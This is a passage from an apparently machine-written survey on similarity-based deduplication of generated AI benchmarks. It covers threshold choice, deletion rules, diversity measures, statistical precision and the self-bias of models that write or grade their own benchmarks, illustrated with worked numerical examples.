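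These figures are for pairs of a training item and a test question, not pairs of questions in one benchmark. A similarity of 0.8 may be unusual in the first case, because training data contains all kinds of text, but common among questions that one generator wrote from one chapter. If so, a smaller share of the question pairs above 0.8 would be duplicates. Embedding models also produce similarity scores in different ranges. The result supports the idea that duplicates become more common as similarity rises, but it doesn't show how accurate FLAME's threshold of 0.90 is.

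A training item counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. This included more general problems, such as sorting any list when the test question asks for three numbers in order. The reverse doesn't hold, since someone who can order three numbers may not know how to sort a long list. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two questions covers the other. This could matter when deciding which one to delete from a benchmark.

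Standard methods for removing leaked questions from training data found few of these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Most of these methods look for matching strings of text, so this is mainly evidence against string matching. However, one method used code embeddings with a threshold of 0.8, and it removed only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates. Apparently, a threshold that is informative with one embedding model can be almost useless with another.

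The study by Spiesberger and colleagues shows that the closest embedding match is often not a duplicate. For CodeForces, the most similar training item was a duplicate for only 28% of the questions, but 76% had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. The study can't show how many duplicates embeddings miss altogether, because it used embeddings to choose which pairs to judge.

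### Similarity as a first pass

The best argument for using embeddings is that they require far fewer model calls. Comparing every pair among FLAME's 1,854 questions would take about 1.7 million calls to a judge model, while an embedding model processes each question only once, and comparing the embeddings then takes very little computation. Embeddings can quickly rule out most pairs, and a judge or a person can examine the rest.

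Embedding similarity is good enough when the differences are coarse. It distinguished a set of solutions that all used one method from a set that mixed two, and similarity scores for programming exercises were clearly related to the chance that an exercise was a duplicate. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer reject embeddings as a basis for automatic grading, but they think embeddings can help people explore a large set of answers, for example by finding related solutions to review together.

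Spiesberger and colleagues used similarity only to choose candidates for a judge. FLAME deletes every question above its similarity threshold without a second check, so it relies on cosine similarity to make fine distinctions between methods, where the evidence for it is weakest.

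## What does a similarity threshold remove, and what does it miss?

Which questions a similarity filter deletes depends on its threshold, how it turns matching pairs into deletions, and how many questions it compares. When reviewers checked a sample of mathematics problems that a threshold of 0.80 would remove, 52 of 59 were not duplicates. A threshold of 0.95 was much more precise but missed more than a third of the known duplicates.

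### From matching pairs to deletions

The filter embeds every question, computes the cosine similarity of each pair, and deletes questions until no remaining pair is at or above the threshold. Deleting either question in a matching pair removes the match, so the filter can keep either one.

FLAME uses greedy deletion, which drops any question that is too similar to one already kept, so the result depends on the order in which the questions are processed. Suppose question b matches both a and c at a threshold of 0.90, but a and c have a similarity of only 0.80. Greedy deletion keeps only b if b comes first, and otherwise keeps both a and c.

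A filter can instead link every matching pair, group all questions joined by a chain of links, and keep one question per group. The order of the questions then doesn't affect how many it keeps. But a, b and c form a single group, so if the filter keeps a, it deletes c, even though the similarity of a and c is well below the threshold.

Long chains of links can merge items that don't belong together. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) grouped linked identities in a face recognition dataset to find people who appeared under two names. They warn that a threshold within the normal range of similarity between different people links much of the dataset into one giant group. Their own threshold of 0.70 seems safe, since it produced 2,357 links among 93,431 identities and the largest group had seven members.

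Sordo and colleagues describe a rule that discards a question if it is too similar to any other question in its group. Taken literally, this deletes both members of every duplicate pair. They probably meant greedy deletion, because they also describe going through the set and keeping dissimilar items. But a developer who implemented the rule as written would lose many more questions.

Projects also differ in which copy they keep. FLAME keeps whichever question the generator wrote first. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a theorem-proving system, keeps curated problems over machine-made paraphrases and older sources over newer ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a benchmark of short factual questions, favours questions that are difficult for leading models. This last rule also filters for difficulty, so it may favour questions with wrong answer keys.

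### Which pairs does the filter compare?

Filters for model-written data originally measured word overlap. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) added a new instruction to their pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used embeddings to find training images and texts with nearly the same content in a different form.

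Comparing every pair of the 440 million images Abbas and colleagues used would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons. They therefore sorted the embeddings into 50,000 clusters and compared images only within a cluster, which cut the number to under 5 trillion. As a result, the filter misses any duplicates that fall into different clusters, however similar they are.

*Pythagoras-Prover* divides its problems into chunks of 5,000, with an overlap of 100 between neighbouring chunks. According to the paper, the overlap guarantees that the filter compares duplicates on either side of a boundary, but this is true only if the copies are close together in the list. The filter never compares a problem in the first chunk with its copy in the ninth. FLAME likewise doesn't compare questions from different chapters, although a benchmark of a few thousand questions is small enough to compare every pair.

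### How projects choose a threshold

Many projects take their threshold from convention. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives school mathematics problems a new story but keeps the numbers and answer, then deletes rewrites that are too similar to the original or to each other. It justifies its threshold as a widely recognised value. *Pixelis* (2026), which filters images for a visual reasoning model, also cites common practice.

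Other projects checked results before choosing a threshold. *FineVision* (2025), a collection of images and text for training, set its threshold by manual tuning. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) split sentences into separate claims and delete repeated ones. They compared their threshold with a lower one, which flagged 10 to 11 percentage points more, and a higher one, which missed paraphrases. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for software bugs, tuned its thresholds on labelled pairs of bug reports.

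| Work | What the similarity score is based on | Threshold | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | embeddings of a question and its correct answer | 0.90 | set in advance |
| Singh and colleagues | word counts of mathematics problems | 0.85 | convention |
| *Pixelis* | embeddings of images | 0.93 | convention |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | embeddings of factual questions | 0.77 | "works well" |
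| *FineVision* | embeddings of images | 0.95 | manual tuning |
| Tran and colleagues | embeddings of claims | 0.92 | compared with 0.80 and 0.95 |
| *PROBE* | embeddings of bug reports | 0.57 and 0.65 | labelled duplicates |

These numbers are not on a common scale. For example, the questions "What is the chance of at least one head in ten tosses?" and "What is the chance of exactly one head in ten tosses?" have 12 and 11 words, with none repeated within a question, and share 10. The cosine similarity of their word counts is 10 / √(12 × 11) = 0.87, so a filter like the one Singh and colleagues use would treat them as duplicates, although their answers are very different. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words across both questions, is 10 / 13 = 0.77.

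*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that applies Jaccard similarity to sequences of seven characters, with a threshold of 0.95. The filter catches copies with small edits but, according to the report, can miss paraphrases and translations. Spiesberger and colleagues found that embeddings were usually better than word overlap at separating reworded duplicates from other pairs.

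The right threshold also depends on what the filter is for. Singh and colleagues want new wording for the same calculation. Under FLAME's prompt, questions with the same mental steps are duplicates, so every rewrite they keep would count as one. *PROBE* can use low thresholds because a judge reviews every match, so a false match adds only one extra call. On new pairs, its thresholds matched 472 of 474 duplicates.

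*An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) is about software that reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. A similarity threshold of 0.80 gave the best F1 score on labelled question pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and weights them equally, which a benchmark developer may not want to do.

Abbas and colleagues judged their thresholds by training image models on the images that remained. At a similarity of about 0.93, the filter removed 37% of the images with no loss of accuracy. At about 0.88, it removed half, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. These results show that the deleted images added little to accuracy, but not that they were duplicates. As the threshold falls, the filter begins to match different images of similar objects, such as two golden retrievers in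 two parks. Losing one of these hardly affects training on hundreds of millions of images, but a similar loss matters more in a benchmark because it has far fewer questions.

### A test with human labels

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured the errors of several thresholds in decontamination, a related task in which developers delete training problems that match benchmark questions. Xin compared 16 open collections of mathematics problems, totaling about 1.67 million items, with 1,949 questions from six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500. Exact matching, word overlap and embeddings produced 21,796 candidate pairs.

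Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the similarity scores or each other's labels. A pair counted as contamination if the problems were the same or if the training item gave away the solution to the benchmark question. Problems that shared a template but used different numbers did not count. The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the disagreements. Xin used 448 pairs for calibration and held back 146. The held-back pairs involved different benchmark questions and three collections that the calibration pairs did not cover.

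Precision measured on pairs doesn't show whether deleting an item was a mistake, because an item that differs from one benchmark question may copy another. Xin therefore drew five items from each collection, 80 in all, and had reviewers check every candidate match for each item. The last two columns below come from this second sample.

| Threshold | Precision, calibration | Recall, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Sampled items removed | Confirmed false removals |
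|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 59 | 52 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |

Before the review, Xin set a target of at least 90% precision on the calibration pairs, counting uncertain cases as errors, but no threshold came close to it. A rule that used a judge's verdicts for many of the uncertain matches reached 98% precision and recall on the held-out pairs.

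The missed target is weaker evidence against embeddings than it looks, because every filter in the table also removed every pair that a word-overlap rule flagged, whatever its cosine similarity. Xin weighted the pairs to represent all the candidates, and the published figures imply a weighted total of about 235 contaminated calibration pairs. The word-overlap rule alone wrongly flagged 285. Even if the embeddings had found every contaminated pair and added no errors, precision would have been 235 / (235 + 285), or 45%, so no threshold could have met the target.

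Precision on the held-out pairs fell from 0.82 to 0.70 when the threshold rose from 0.95 to 0.98 because, at 0.98, the embeddings added no matches to those the word-overlap rule had already found.

By the same figures, the embeddings at a threshold of 0.95 added about 139 correct matches and 5 wrong ones on the held-out pairs, a precision of 97%. On the calibration pairs, they added about 31 correct matches and 63 wrong ones, a precision of 33%. These are weighted estimates from a small number of labelled pairs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a threshold that works on one collection can fail on another.

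The recall figures are probably too high. They count only contamination that the candidate search found, and most candidates were in the sample because their cosine similarity was at least 0.80, so a filter with that threshold was almost certain to catch them. The item sample is also small. At 0.90, 3 of 7 removals were false, which is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 82%. The rate at 0.80, 52 of 59, is more precise, but Xin cautions that it may not hold for all 16,067 items that the filter would remove.

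These rates may not apply to a filter inside a benchmark. Under FLAME's definition, two problems with the same template and different numbers are duplicates, so some of the removals that Xin counts as false would be correct. False removals also have different consequences. The 0.80 threshold removed less than 1% of the training data, so a developer might accept many false removals to keep benchmark questions out. In a benchmark, a false removal discards a valid question without any such benefit.

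### How small error rates add up

The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of questions. A benchmark of 1,000 distinct questions contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it makes about 500 false matches. Each question is in 999 pairs, so on average it has about one false match.

With greedy deletion, a question survives if it matches none of those already kept. Let p be the chance that the filter wrongly flags a pair, and k the number of questions kept so far. The next question survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. If t is the number of questions processed, k grows at the rate

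dk/dt = e^(−pk)

Starting from k = 0, the solution is k = ln(1 + pt) / p. For a set of n questions with c = pn, the share kept is therefore

ln(1 + c) / c

Here c = 1000 × 0.001 = 1, so the filter keeps a fraction ln 2, or about 69%, of a benchmark that had no duplicates, and deletes the other 31%.

The table applies the same 0.1% error rate to sets of different sizes. The last column uses standard results for networks in which links form at random.

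| Distinct questions | Average false matches per question | Kept by greedy deletion | Kept by merging groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 95 | 95 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 405 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 693 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,099 | 324 |

Merging matching questions into groups and keeping one from each group leaves fewer questions from a set of 2,000 than from a set of 1,000. Once each question has more than one false match on average, a giant group starts to form. At 2,000 questions, this group contains about 80% of the set, and the filter keeps only one question from it.

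Filtering each chapter separately, as FLAME does, protects against this because each question has far fewer possible matches. The number of questions per chapter still matters. FLAME's published counts are consistent with 20 candidates per chapter in Personal Finance, where the filter removed 6.6% of accepted questions, and 40 in Corporate Finance, where it removed 13.2%. If the filter flagged pairs at the same rate in both, the formula would give about 12.2% for Corporate Finance. The Corporate Finance rate may therefore be higher because the generator wrote twice as many questions per chapter, not because the questions are more alike.

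The subject probably also affects the share of questions removed. Machine Learning also fits 20 candidates per chapter, but the filter removed only 3.3% of its questions. The formula doesn't distinguish false matches from real ones, so it can't show how many of the removed questions were duplicates.

### Why templated topics shrink first

In practice, false matches cluster rather than occurring independently. Embeddings respond to shared wording and setting, so the errors are concentrated in topics whose questions follow a template, such as pricing a bond from its coupon, maturity and interest rate.

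Suppose 32 of the 1,000 questions are about bonds, each tests something different, and the filter flags every pair of them and no other pair. That makes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 false matches, again about 0.1% of all pairs. Greedy deletion now removes 31 questions instead of about 307, but it leaves only one question about bonds. If the filter flagged a random half of the bond pairs, about five of the 32 questions would remain.

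As a developer lowers the similarity threshold, templated topics shrink first, because even distinct questions within them have high similarity scores. A topic can therefore nearly disappear even when the overall removal rate is low.

*FineVision* reports both false matches and missed duplicates among images at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above the threshold, so the filter treated them as duplicates. Some hand drawings that were real duplicates scored just below it. Raising the threshold would keep the charts but miss more duplicate drawings, and lowering it would do the opposite.

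Some templated questions may be worth removing even if they aren't strictly duplicates. The original SimpleQA has 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the benchmark. They test different facts, since a model may answer one correctly and another incorrectly, but few users would want one narrow topic to have so much weight. Removing most of these questions is reasonable for the sake of topic balance, which a developer could achieve more directly by limiting the number of questions per topic.

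Some projects adjust the filter to account for templates. *Pixelis* keeps certain pairs of images that share a background but differ in the foreground. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for filtering web pages, criticises fixed thresholds such as 0.95 for removing too much near the boundary, and uses a weighted vote for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.

*FAB-Bench* (2026), which generates benchmarks about semiconductor manufacturing, rejects questions whose similarity is above a threshold that varies with the content. The stated reason for varying it is that specialised questions share technical terms even when they are substantively different. That justifies a higher threshold for specialised content, but *FAB-Bench* uses 0.70 for its most specialised content and 0.80 for its least, so the filter rejects more of the questions the rule is supposed to protect. A further step called "progressive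 relaxation" lowers the threshold by 0.05 at a time, which also makes the filter stricter. Unless the software differs from the published formulas, both adjustments have the opposite of their intended effect.

Dai and colleagues used a more principled method to set the threshold for finding people who were in both a training set and a test set. For each of 4,000 faces, they found the closest match, excluding the person's own entry. They then set the threshold so that only 0.1% of these matches exceeded it. This gave 0.52, while an earlier project had chosen 0.70 by hand. The method accounts for the number of comparisons, which matters because the best match among two million faces is usually closer than the best match among a thousand.

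A benchmark developer could do the same with questions that people have confirmed are distinct, and set a separate threshold for each topic. In a topic where distinct questions often score above 0.95, the right threshold might be so high that the filter removes only near-copies.

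## Does deduplication make a benchmark more diverse and its scores more reliable?

Deleting similar questions can raise a benchmark's diversity score even when those questions tested different things. It can also stop one repeated skill from getting too much weight. But it doesn't make the overall score more precise unless new questions replace the deleted ones, because even a near-copy usually adds some information.

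### Three measures of diversity

The most common measure of diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance, the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of question embeddings. A set of identical questions scores 0, and a set in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0 scores 1.

The second measure comes from *The Vendi Score* (2022) and estimates how many completely dissimilar questions would be as diverse as the set. For n questions, it puts the similarities of all pairs in an n × n matrix, divides every entry by n, and takes the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

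V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two questions with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated questions score 2, two identical questions score 1, and two questions with a similarity of 0.90, FLAME's threshold, score 1.22.

The third measure uses a list of N topics instead of embeddings. If a share pₖ of the questions belongs to topic k, the normalised entropy is

H / ln N, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

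It is 0 when all the questions are on one topic and 1 when they are spread evenly.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures that use embeddings. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of categories, in how evenly the items were spread over them, or in how different the categories were. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three kinds of difference, and graph entropy did best overall. The categories in their text data were Wikipedia topics, so the test doesn't show whether any measure can detect when two questions need the same skill.

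Mean pairwise distance also barely changes when questions are duplicated. If 500 completely dissimilar questions each appear twice, only 500 of the 499,500 pairs are copies, and the mean distance is 0.999 instead of 1. The Vendi score is 500, half of what 1,000 dissimilar questions would get. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants of the Vendi score and recommends the one most sensitive to duplicates for detecting them.

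### Higher scores without better coverage

This can happen when a filter keeps only one of the 32 distinct bond questions in a benchmark of 1,000. Suppose the benchmark covers 31 topics almost evenly, every pair of bond questions has a similarity of 0.95, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 969 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
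| Vendi score | 905 | 969 |
| Normalised entropy over 31 topics | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The benchmark now tests almost nothing about bonds, yet both embedding measures have improved. The improvement is circular because the filter deletes the close pairs that lower both measures. The problem is worse for another measure that Su and colleagues list, the smallest distance between any two items. A filter that compares every pair with a threshold of 0.90 guarantees that this distance is at least 0.10, whatever the questions test.

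*InfoSynth*, a pipeline that generates Python problems, has a milder form of the same problem. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, treat the embeddings of a benchmark as samples from a distribution q and those of an older dataset as samples from p. They define diversity and novelty as

diversity = −∫ q(x) ln q(x) dx

novelty = ∫ q(x) ln (q(x) / p(x)) dx

Diversity is high when the new problems are spread out, and novelty is high when they lie where the older dataset has few problems. Garg and colleagues estimate both from the distances between each problem and its near neighbours. In one version of the pipeline, the generator writes three candidates at a time and keeps the two least similar to the existing problems. Diversity rose, as expected from a rule that selects for distance.

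GPT-4o-mini also labeled the topics of the problems. Of the ten most common topics, most appeared in a larger share of the generated problems than of the original ones. This is better evidence of coverage, because the labels don't depend on the embeddings.

The number of questions can also distort these comparisons. Neighbours are closer together in a larger set, so the diversity estimate falls as the set grows. Garg and colleagues therefore compare samples of equal size. Otherwise, deleting questions at random could raise the estimate.

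### Variety among valid questions

A generator can also get a high diversity score by writing bad questions. *YourBench* (2025), a system that generates benchmarks from documents, compared 26 generators. Three annotators rated each of 2,000 sampled questions, and a question counted as valid if at least two annotators found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document. The diversity score combined mean pairwise distance with entropy over groups of similar embeddings.

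| Generator | Share valid | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.93 |

o3 mini wrote the most valid questions but had the lowest diversity score, while the generator with the highest diversity score wrote more invalid questions than the other three compared here. DeepSeek V3 did well on both validity and diversity, so a generator doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. The diversity scores are scaled to the range seen across the 26 models, so o3 mini's questions could be only slightly less diverse than the rest.

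Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, similarly found that GPT-4.1's questions were clear, correct and well supported by the source text, but less varied, as measured by average cosine similarity, than those of most other generators.

Majurski and Matuszek also compared models' accuracy on the generated multiple-choice questions with their accuracy on human-written questions about the same texts. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4.1's questions and 0.82 for those from Llama 4 Maverick, the best generator on this test. Low variety may have contributed to the difference, but the study can't separate its effect from that of other faults. GPT-4.1-mini's correlation was only 0.28, apparently because it wrote long questions that revealed too much, and nearly every model answered them correctly.

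Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed a measure that gives no credit for invalid outputs. They call it effective semantic diversity:

(number of distinct meanings among the valid outputs) / (number of all outputs)

One study compared the diversity of model-written programs on 108 open-ended programming tasks. It counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and it treated two programs as having the same meaning if all their results matched. The base version of Llama 3.1 looked more diverse by average cosine distance than the versions with further training, but very few of its programs were valid. When only valid programs were counted, models trained on human preferences came out ahead. Their valid programs were less varied, but they wrote so many more of them that they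 produced more distinct ones overall.

The same idea would suit benchmarks. Suppose two generators each write 100 questions. The first produces 96 valid questions that test 30 different skills, and the second produces 81 that test 60. The first scores 0.30 and the second 0.60, so the second is more useful despite its extra invalid questions. The difficulty is deciding which questions test the same skill. For code, running a program settles this, but most questions need a judge model or an expert.

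Shypula and colleagues also define a less strict version that compares pairs of programs. It counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so five identical valid programs and five invalid ones score 25/45, or 0.56. They score 0.10 under the first formula.

### Does heavier filtering produce harder benchmarks?

Garg and colleagues report that harder benchmarks had higher rejection rates. Their pipeline rejects a problem if the generator, GPT-4o, can't write a solution that passes its own tests. The table shows the share of problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved in each of their six datasets. MBPP and LeetCode are the older collections that supplied the starting problems.

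| Starting problems | Selected for low similarity? | Rejected | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | no | 46% | 65% |
| MBPP | yes | 43% | 75% |
| MBPP, made harder | no | 78% | 57% |
| MBPP, made harder | yes | 53% | 66% |
| LeetCode | no | 84% | 42% |
| LeetCode | yes | 82% | 48% |

The rejection rates are based on reading the published "filtered" counts as the number of problems kept. The paper describes them as problems removed, but the counts are consistent with the pass rates only if they are the final dataset sizes.

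The association is strong, probably because difficulty leads to rejection. GPT-4o is more likely to fail on harder problems, and the filter removes the problems it couldn't solve. This should leave each dataset easier than the candidates it started with. Garg and colleagues found that filtering lowered novelty, and they suggest that the more novel problems were harder for the generator to solve.

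Selecting for low similarity made the problems easier for Claude in all three comparisons. Garg and colleagues think this is because the generator struggles to write difficult problems that are far from its starting examples. A developer who selects for embedding diversity may therefore end up with an easier benchmark.

### Coverage of a topic list

A topic list can show gaps in coverage that embedding-based measures miss. Islam and colleagues used the chapters of FLAME's textbooks as topics and had GPT-5-mini assign questions from existing benchmarks to them. They measured coverage with normalised entropy, which is 1 when questions are spread evenly across topics. FLAME scored between 0.96 and nearly 1.00 in its three domains, while the existing benchmarks scored between 0.60 and 0.84.

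This comparison favours FLAME, because its pipeline generated questions for every chapter, while the other benchmarks were not designed to cover those books. It also favours larger sets of questions. FLAME's counts suggest there are 53 machine learning chapters. The 21 questions from Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.68, but if each chapter is a topic, they could have scored at most ln 21 / ln 53 = 0.77, even with every question on a different chapter.

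The high entropy is also weak evidence about the effect of deduplication. If the pipeline generates the same number of questions for every chapter, entropy starts close to 1, and the filter can hardly raise it. In Corporate Finance, the filter removed 104 questions and the entropy was still 0.997. Entropy also doesn't measure variety within a chapter, so 20 copies of one question count the same as 20 different questions from that chapter.

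Some developers plan for variety before generating questions instead of filtering for it afterwards. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for benchmarks of systems that search a document collection before answering. For each question, the tool draws one category, such as "factual" or "open-ended", from each of several lists and tells the generator to write a question that fits them. The standard lists allow 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, before counting types of user.

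Filice and colleagues define diversity as covering many questions that people would ask, which is a better target than distance between embeddings. However, several of their categories change only a question's phrasing. This is useful for testing a search system, where users' wording matters, but it could leave a benchmark of financial skills with the same question in several styles.

### How duplicates affect a score

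Duplicate questions give some skills extra weight. If duplicates raise a skill's share of a benchmark from 1% to 5%, a model that is 40 points better at that skill than at everything else gains 1.6 points overall. Deleting the duplicates corrects this, provided the filter finds them and doesn't also delete distinct questions.

To remove repeats, *YourBench* groups questions with a similarity above 0.9, keeps one from each group, and multiplies that question's weight by the size of the group. The reasoning is that generators produce more questions about important ideas. This is plausible when several models independently produce questions about the same idea. But *YourBench* also lists overlapping passages of text as a source of repeats, and that overlap is unrelated to importance.

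Human-written benchmarks also contain near-duplicate questions. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) checked MMLU and found that about one question in 20 had a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 0.985 or more. *SimpleQA Verified* suggests that many of the similar questions in SimpleQA came from individual writers who had an incentive to repeat themselves.

Duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

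design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same group. For 1,000 questions in groups of 5 with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the benchmark is about as precise as one with 333 independent questions. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 points if the groups are ignored.

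It may seem that a developer should delete four questions from each group, but that would leave only 200.

| Correlation within groups | Equivalent independent questions if all 1,000 stay | If one per group stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

Deleting questions loses information unless the correlation is perfect. With r = 0.5, it raises the true standard error from 2.2 to 2.8 points. It saves computation and makes the simple formula for the standard error correct, but precision improves only if the developer replaces the deleted questions with new ones that test something else.

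If the groups are known, keeping every question is better than deleting some. A developer can average the results within each group and then across groups, so that each group has equal weight. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how strongly the results within a group are correlated.

These need enough groups to work well, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals can fail for small benchmarks with grouped questions. It favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

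### The value of near-variants

Variants with changed numbers can be worth keeping because they test consistency. A model may correctly answer that 12 guests make 66 handshakes because that question was in its training data. If it also answers correctly for 30 and 47 guests, it is probably using the right method.

Suppose two models each score 80% on 200 groups of five question variants. The first model gets either all five variants in a group right or all five wrong, so it fully solves 80% of the groups. The second model's mistakes are independent, so it fully solves only 0.8⁵, or 33%. After deduplication leaves one question per group, both models still score about 80%, and the benchmark no longer shows this difference. Correlation within groups complicates estimates of average accuracy, but it is worth measuring here because it shows how consistently a model answers variants of the same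 question.

This works only if the developer labels the variants and scores them as a group. Variants that a generator produces by accident, such as ten for one method and none for another, mostly distort each method's weight in the score.

Variants matter less if the only aim is to rank models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) removes two kinds of redundant questions, those that share the same content and those that produce similar results across models. With 200 times fewer questions, 95% of the rankings changed by no more than 10%. A ranking by average score can stay mostly the same after that much deletion, but the remaining questions can't show whether a model reliably solves variants of the same problem.

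### Do model rankings change?

Few experiments compare model rankings before and after deduplication. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, which studied four benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then either kept one question per group or changed the questions' weights. Scores changed by up to 10%, and at least one model moved five places in the rankings.

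Those are the largest changes, and the groups came from the models' results, not from the text. Questions with similar embeddings tended to have similar results, but Ailem and colleagues think the models' shared weaknesses were the more likely cause. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that overlapping questions were not the main reason for similar scores across cybersecurity tasks. A text-based filter may therefore leave much of the correlation.

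Any such experiment also needs a comparison with random deletion. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cut a benchmark of true and false statements from 790 pairs to 476 by removing pairs that a model could answer from superficial features. The new ranking of 14 models correlated with the old one at 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.961 but fell below 0.915 in 8% of them, so the smaller sample alone could explain the change.

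Models with close scores are the most likely to swap ranks when questions are removed from a benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only questions that showed little sign of favouring one family of models. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed, but on the benchmark WinoGrande, about a third of the pairs within one point of each other changed order. Deleting questions at random had a similar effect.

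There is even less evidence for generated benchmarks. *YourBench* exactly reproduced MMLU's ranking of eight models when it averaged scores over seven subjects, but it didn't test the same questions without deduplication. Majurski and Matuszek tried using embeddings to remove repeated topics before generation and found no satisfactory improvement. They kept the repeated topics because the same topic in a different passage led to a different question.

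## Does an automatically built benchmark favour the models that built it?

An automatically built benchmark usually favours the model that built it. In a test on translation, each of three leading models came first on the benchmark it had written and graded. The advantage seems to go mainly to the builder, because when researchers replaced the generator in a different benchmark, the order of the remaining models hardly changed.

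### How a builder can gain

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark by writing the questions, writing the answer keys or grading the answers. Its questions may stay within topics and wording it handles well. Its answer keys may contain mistakes that it repeats when it attempts the questions. As a judge, it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

The gain from wrong keys can't exceed their share of the benchmark. If 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the generator repeats 25 of those mistakes as a solver, it gains 2.5 percentage points over an equally good model that never matches a wrong key. A difficulty filter can make this gain much larger. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the filter kept 185 questions, 49 of them with wrong keys. A generator that repeated half of those mistakes would gain about 13 points.

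The solver in an agreement filter also helps to build the benchmark, and it can gain an advantage without writing a question or grading an answer. In the same example, the filter kept 815 questions, of which the solver had answered 812 correctly. An equally good model that makes its mistakes on other questions would score only about 90%. The real gap would be smaller because models' mistakes overlap.

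### Three models that each came first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich separately measured the effects of writing a benchmark and of grading it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. These are low-resource languages, meaning that models have relatively little text to learn them from. All three models translated every text into English, and each model then scored, from 1 to 6, all translations of the texts it had written. The models graded without an answer key, so errors in a key could not have affected the scores.

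For each text, Xu and colleagues turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

The self-bias of a model is

(its rank on its own benchmark) − (its average rank on the other models' benchmarks)

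For Claude this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550. A negative value means the model does better on its own benchmark than on the other models' benchmarks.

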